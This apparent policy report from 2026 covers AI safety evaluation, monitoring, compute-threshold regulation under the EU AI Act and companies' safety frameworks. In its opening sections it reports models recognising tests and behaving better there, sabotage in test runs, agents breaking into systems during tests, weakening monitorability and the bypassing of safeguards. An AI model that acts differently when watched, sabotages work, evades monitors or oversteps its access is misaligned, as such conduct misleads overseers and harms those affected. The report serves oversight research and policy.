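A behavioural test is useful only if the model would act the same way outside it. In a November 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the temptation looked planted.

Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. If it fails at rate g in those and at rate f everywhere else, then

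measured failure rate = q × g + (1 − q) × f

Suppose an old model never recognises a test and fails 10 percent of the time. Its successor also fails 10 percent of the time in real use, but it recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them. Its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 10 percent, or 2 percent, so a developer would see a fivefold improvement even though the new model is no safer in real use.

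UK AISI found this ambiguity when it replayed the scenario behind its own incident (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often than older ones but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or only better at spotting the test. Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no clear difference. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, which is what made Claude's break-ins dangerous.

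Rare failures are hard to measure even when a model suspects nothing. If n test runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at 95 percent confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered no company records in 20 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 percent. The imaginary payment agent that needed a failure rate below one in a million would have to complete 3 million test runs without an error, and those runs would have to resemble its real work. Capability tests have problems as well, as METR found when cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made its time horizon almost impossible to estimate.

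### The missing safety scores

Outsiders cannot easily check whether one company's models are safer than another's, or safer than they were a year ago. Stanford HAI reviewed which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The review covered nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities, such as fairness and truthfulness. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 possible results on safety and related qualities. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two of these.

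A company with a blank may still have tested its model. Stanford HAI notes that developers run their own safety tests and attack their own models before release. But each company chooses its own tests and often changes them, so the results can't be compared across companies or years as capability scores can. Some blanks are justified, since a fairness test for hiring software may be useless for medical software. Blanks for jailbreak resistance are harder to justify, because testers can measure it in much the same way on any chatbot.

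Even a complete set of scores would not provide a single measure of safety. The same report cites recent studies in which training that improved one quality, such as safety or privacy, worsened another, such as accuracy or fairness.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Developers who cannot be sure that a model is aligned can watch what it does and step in. They commonly use a second model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Barak's most hopeful observation is based on this practice. In August 2025, METR found that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still struggled to evade such monitors.

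UK AISI predicted in May 2026 that monitoring would become less effective unless developers acted to protect it. It then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that monitoring matters more because alignment remains unsolved.

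Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a safeguard that training could weaken by accident. It helps only if the model cannot easily control what its reasoning reveals. METR trained four models on a small number of examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. Their average success at following such instructions on unrelated tasks then rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. That rate is still low, but the increase suggests that ordinary training in following instructions could gradually make written reasoning less trustworthy.

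A weaker monitor stops fewer failures before they do damage and gives developers a less accurate count of the failures that occurred.

### What has improved and what remains unknown

The best-defended systems have become more resistant to jailbreaks, mainly for requests about biology. Developers have also become much better at removing a specific kind of misbehaviour once they find it, and the best training methods improve behaviour in some situations the training data did not cover.

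Open-weight models remain easy to misuse, and in late 2025 determined experts could still bypass the safeguards on every system UK AISI had tested. Behaviour in unfamiliar scenarios has not improved steadily from one model to the next, and models are becoming harder to monitor.

Nobody can yet measure how often models fail badly in real use, so the failure rate in the harm formula is unknown for the failures that matter most. Nor can anyone yet measure how much of models' good behaviour in tests depends on recognising the test. The evidence supports Barak's claim that alignment has improved in some respects. His further claim, that it has improved too slowly for the rising stakes, is plausible but remains a judgement.

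## How laws keep up, and how compute thresholds age

Legislators have to write rules for AI without knowing how often models fail badly in real use. A major law also usually takes years, while METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025.

### Why law arrives late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control" over new technologies: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time a technology's effects are clear, too much depends on it for change to be easy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces this later loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. AI already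 has such groups, including the companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in 2011 of a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. A related problem is that legislators may not know what to forbid in a new technology. Either problem can exist without the other. Quicker procedures would help a legislature that foresees the dangers but takes five years to pass each law. If a legislature can act quickly but does not know what to forbid, better research would help.

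AI's version of the knowledge problem is the evidence dilemma. Officials who wait for proof may act too late, but Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that those who act early may entrench measures that don't work. Developers also withhold much of the information that would help, such as what a model's training data contains.

Evidence also goes out of date while experts are assembling it. The report came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. According to the report, agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about an hour, with an 80 percent success rate.

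Bengio and colleagues write that AI development "outpaces traditional governance cycles". Their report's executive summary is milder about technical safeguards, which it describes as improving but still significantly limited. For example, attackers now find it harder to get harmful answers, but sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, goes further. It describes the central warning of its *Preliminary Report* as being that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. Citing both reports for that claim would overstate what Bengio and colleagues conclude in their summary.

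### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law so far, and its history shows where the time goes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives most of these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on its content |
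| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, but without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) |
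| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and now underlie products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a half after the proposal, and legislators added a chapter on such models during the negotiations. The Commission could first fine developers of these models five years and three months after the proposal. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they became about 5,000 times as large in that time.

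Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, have taken longer. The Act sets general requirements for these systems and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

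The EU therefore postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament voted on the law on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, so the postponement has disappointed critics of heavy regulation as well as people who wanted the rules sooner.

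### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and restrict access to them. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

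The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes them from the developers' side. In September a Commission spokesman reminded companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall can work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it can't retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

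The summer's break-ins by AI agents during safety tests gave the office its first difficult case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Legislators had written the rules mainly for models already on the market, but some of the harm occurred before release.

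By late November the Commission was still gathering facts. It had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how those incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much compute they use.

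### Why laws count FLOP

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act identifies such models mainly by a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can classify models in other ways, but the threshold is the most concrete.

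California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They mainly require transparency from large developers, who must, for example, publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Training compute is a convenient measure for legislators. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It tends to rise with capability, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But outsiders can't easily check it. By July 2024 only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, though researchers estimated that several others had, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial developers don't publish how much compute they use for training.

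### How a threshold ages

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold equal to the largest training run of the day. With training compute growing fivefold a year, after t years

largest run / threshold = 5ᵗ

and the threshold lies 25 times below the frontier after two years. Meanwhile training methods improve about threefold a year, so the compute needed to reproduce a given ability falls:

compute needed / threshold = 1 / 3ᵗ

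| Years since the law | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold | Compute needed to match a model that was at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% of the threshold |
| 1 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 25 | 11% |
| 3 | 125 | 4% |

The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, while missing some that are as capable as those it was meant to cover. The threefold figure is uncertain, and the compute needed can fall faster for a company that only copies last year's best model.

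The EU and California compute thresholds were below the frontier from the start. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, five times the EU threshold that negotiators agreed on that December. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, already five times California's threshold when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how a capable model can stay under the line. The company's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters (the model's numbers that take part in processing each token) and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3 needed

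6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or a third of the EU threshold. R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 with much less additional compute, scores 10 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That score doesn't make R1 dangerous. But a threshold chosen in 2023 to identify the most capable models failed to catch one that was more capable than any model of 2023.

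Bengio and colleagues point out that reasoning models create another gap, because a threshold based on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses while it answers.

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious safety failure than covering too many models. Covering too many mostly takes money and attention, since a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't become less capable when larger ones appear. This can still weaken oversight if inspectors spend their time on models that nobody worries about.

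### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold:

| Training compute | Models by April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They first project that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40 percent of it goes into training released models, falling to 30 percent in 2027, and divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, models that each took ten times as much compute to train received about ten times as much in total (they allow for 8 to 12.6 times), so there were roughly as many of them. Each tenfold range of training compute therefore contains roughly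 the same number of models. A fixed threshold captures one more such range whenever the frontier rises tenfold, which takes 17 months at fivefold growth a year.

Regulators may have to supervise fewer or more models than the forecast suggests. Some models will be available only in China, and the AI Act may not cover image generators. On the other hand, companies that modify someone else's model may fall under the rules, and Epoch AI's database, which the forecast uses, leaves out many lesser-known models. With those caveats, the central forecast for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold works out to four or five models per person in the EU's evaluation unit, if the unit stays at its 2026 size of 36 people.

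### Repairing the thresholds

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold, which the Commission can do on its own through a delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest their classification. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

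Raising the threshold also solves only half of the problem. Each year, the Commission would have to multiply the threshold by five to track the frontier, but divide it by three to keep catching models with a particular dangerous ability. The threshold should rise if the rule is meant for unknown dangers in the newest models, and fall if it is meant for a known danger, such as help with biological weapons.

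Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their central forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35. However, regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly keep secret. A model would also no longer be covered once a rival trained a much larger one, even if the smaller model were still dangerous.

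Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed combining the two. Outside testers would examine each model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to aircraft certification. The proposal would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold, and it would depend on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

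Other rules are based on the company instead of the model. SB 53 is partly company-based, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company-based rule still applies when a developer finds a more efficient training method, and it can cover models that the company uses only internally. But it may miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027, so the agency will have to consider whether 10²⁶ FLOP is still a sensible threshold.

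### Where governments moved quickly

Governments can act in less than five years. The EU passed the Digital Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it, and used it to add the ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The original Act took the same institutions more than three years. A postponement that most businesses want is easier to agree on than a new set of duties, but the case shows that procedure alone doesn't determine how fast the EU legislates.

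The United States relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies agreed to the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to a Reuters report from early December, six of them are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, four months after the signing, which is very fast for governance. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company that breaks them faces no fine of the kind the AI Act provides. The deadlines have also not yet passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them.

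How quickly governments can act also depends on the laws they have already passed. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei asked for in September, including outside evaluators, had been law in Europe since August 2025. Because the law was already in place, the AI Office could question companies within weeks of gaining its powers.

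Amodei's June essay defends passing transparency laws before binding rules. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, to gather evidence for later rules. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, but it worsens the pacing problem because legislators have to act twice. Amodei worries that the early steps governments are now taking are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

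### Chips as a means of control

Governments can control AI through hardware in ways they cannot through software. Anyone can copy a training method, but nearly all advanced AI chips depend on two companies, TSMC and ASML, and the largest data centres take about two years to build. That is longer than the EU needed for the Omnibus, so a government that watches construction sites has time to prepare.

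Since October 2022, US export controls have required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The October 2023 rules set a threshold of 4,800 for a single chip, based on its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold, and the H100 scores about 15,800.

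A fixed chip threshold ages differently from a training threshold. Each new generation of chips exceeds the threshold by more, so buyers limited to chips below it fall further behind the best hardware. The controls become stricter over time unless the government relaxes them or buyers get around them, for instance by smuggling chips or renting them in another country.

Chip-security bills pending in the US Congress are aimed at smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method times a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

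maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. A slow reply proves less, because a poor connection also causes delays. Critics worry that requiring location checks could add security weaknesses or push buyers towards other suppliers. The checks also don't reveal what a chip is computing.

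Controlling AI through hardware works best for the largest projects. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a million H100s for about a month, and only a few data centres in the world could provide that many. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10,000 H100s for the same time, or one in every 2,000 of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. As training methods improve, clusters too small for anyone to notice will be able to produce more of the abilities that governments worry about.

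## What AI companies promised to do as capabilities grow

AI companies began writing rules for themselves before any of these laws applied. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. In these safety frameworks, a company states which safeguards it will have in place before a model reaches a given capability. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide most of its content.

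### How a safety framework works

A company names a dangerous ability, decides what level would require stronger protection, and tests its models for that ability during development. The company promises that if a model reaches that level, it will have certain safeguards working before it goes further. For example, a company might decide that a model that could guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon needs filters to block such help and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model. OpenAI tests whether its models have reached "High" or "Critical" capability, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, and publishes the findings in the documents that accompany its models.

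The framework should raise the safety achieved in the coverage ratio whenever the safety needed rises. If a company keeps its promise, the speed of progress matters much less, because the company has to wait for any safeguards that are late. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold also doesn't go out of date each time training methods improve.

These promises depend on the company noticing in time that it has reached a threshold, having safeguards that work, and stopping if it doesn't have them. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress shows how hard it can be to notice in time.

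### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's policy provides two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress across models, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline pace.

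To set the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came entirely from new staff or chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues. The threshold can apply before a doubling happens, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" one.

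Anthropic's public statements changed considerably within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
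| 5 November | METR calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and says this model probably does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The August report also had a private version, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

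METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The confidence interval for METR's October estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Because nobody can measure the quantity exactly, setting an exact threshold leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

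The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But outsiders can't check that expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so the public learned of the decision from a document written for investors.

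Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to watching its own research more closely. It plans to record critical development work and to use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal tests that find more jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined. None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

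### Why tests lag behind models

A company that waits to see a doubling in its results will notice it late. Suppose its pace of progress doubles overnight, and it compares the past 12 months with its old pace. After *m* months it will measure

acceleration = 1 + m/12

or 1.25 after three months and 1.5 after six. The measurement reaches 2 only after a full year, when the company has already made as much progress as it used to make in two. A shorter comparison period would reveal the change sooner, but it would include fewer models, and one unusually good model could trigger a false alarm. Anthropic was therefore right to include expected progress in its threshold, even though this makes the decision harder to check.

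By August 2026, models were scoring too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the results to be very informative, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. It also raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

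When tests are weaker, a company has to rely more on other evidence, such as staff surveys. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that the staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

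METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could replace researchers. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it expected this kind of acceleration.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are automatic filters that screen what users ask or what a model answers. The affected classifiers were meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the past risk, though only to "low". During the gap, the company would have counted these classifiers as a working safeguard even though they were partly missing.

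### The weakened pledges to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. It has since withdrawn that promise. Its current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

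According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped such pledges. Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

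When Anthropic revised its policy, it argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument if a pause by one company would merely send its customers and staff to less careful rivals. It is weaker if the pause would slow the whole field, for instance because rivals copy the leader's methods or because the pause would persuade a government to act.

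The change removes the part of the framework that tied capability to safety. If each company will stop only when the others do, they can all reach a threshold without safeguards and keep going while still complying with their own policies.

Commercial pressure pushes the same way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company is therefore telling investors that its success depends on the same development that it treats as a warning in its safety threshold.

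### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI, publishes its index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers had evidence up to 3 June, and each company's score is the average of their assessments. Future of Life Institute gives these results, among others:

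| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
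| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's efforts to keep very capable AI from escaping human control. The summary's statement that no company exceeds C- in this area is true, but the highest grade in the table is one step lower, at D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

Four companies' overall grades fell from the previous edition and only Meta's rose, but small changes in grades mean little. OpenAI's score was 0.02 below a C+, its winter grade, and Anthropic's was 0.04 below a B-.

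According to the reviewers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full framework, and xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' consent. Most thresholds are qualitative, so a company can often argue that it has not quite reached them.

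The institute has strong views about the dangers of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the review panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. A panel of people who expect AI to be safe by default would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the companies' old and new policies.

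The index also scores companies on information sharing, which accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators. The institute supplemented public documents with a survey of the companies. The four that did not answer it, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, or not answering may itself lower their scores. Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

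Above all, the grades mostly measure what companies do and disclose, not how likely their models are to cause serious harm. The panel says it uses absolute standards, so if those standards stay the same while models become more capable, a company could keep its C+ even as its coverage ratio falls. Because of its June cut-off, the index also leaves out the summer's break-ins by AI agents and everything companies have promised since.

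### Evaluators inside the companies

Public documents can't show whether a company's internal evidence supports its claims. Some companies have therefore let in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work with a company's staff, private data or unreleased models. METR has done most of the published work of this kind, but the terms have varied:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the companies could withhold |
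|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February | Internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public evidence | Any non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment of accelerated research at Anthropic, August to October | Scores of unreleased models, training data on methods and compute, forecasts and interviews | Any non-public information |

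METR's pilot shows that wide access does not have to lead to heavy redaction. It examined whether AI agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

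Anthropic also made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have blocked the review. But the reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report. They started before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

Redaction did the most damage to the assessment of accelerated research, because the best evidence of how fast a company is improving can also be used to improve faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could speed up other labs. That concern is reasonable, and it is also a safety argument, since helping rivals go faster would widen the gap between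 capabilities and safety research and governance.

The drawback is that readers must trust METR's judgment on a question where the evidence is ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. METR's team did not fully agree on the conclusion. METR also did not try out the unreleased models itself, since it neither requested nor received access to them.

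Embedded evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect the access it needs for future work. METR still criticised them, and it had secured the right to reveal that redactions had taken place, but future evaluators might be more cautious.

A government could examine the evidence without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers.

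Even with these limits, embedded evaluators find problems that companies miss. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities that no one could have learned about from reading OpenAI's framework alone. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, though METR has not verified this.

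### How long testers get before release

There is little evidence on testing time because companies don't routinely report it in a form that outsiders can compare. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation helps with tests that a computer can grade, but it may not replace a person who spends weeks looking for unknown weaknesses.

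In 2026, METR's outside reviews of two Anthropic reports came out weeks or months after the reports themselves. METR published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it reviewed, when the model was already on the market. Anthropic published its August risk report 30 days after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered. METR's review of the report's section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, METR's time horizon measure of AI capability would have nearly doubled in those 113 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after the review appeared.

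In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz comments that a delay of this kind would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. He also criticises Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, for not using its power to request an outside review of the August report.

A company's employees can use a model for weeks or months before customers do, and in that time it can do research, write code and help build its successor. More time before release would not cover this period. The Future of Life Institute therefore recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before most of its staff get access, instead of afterwards.

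## The argument that safety should come before speed

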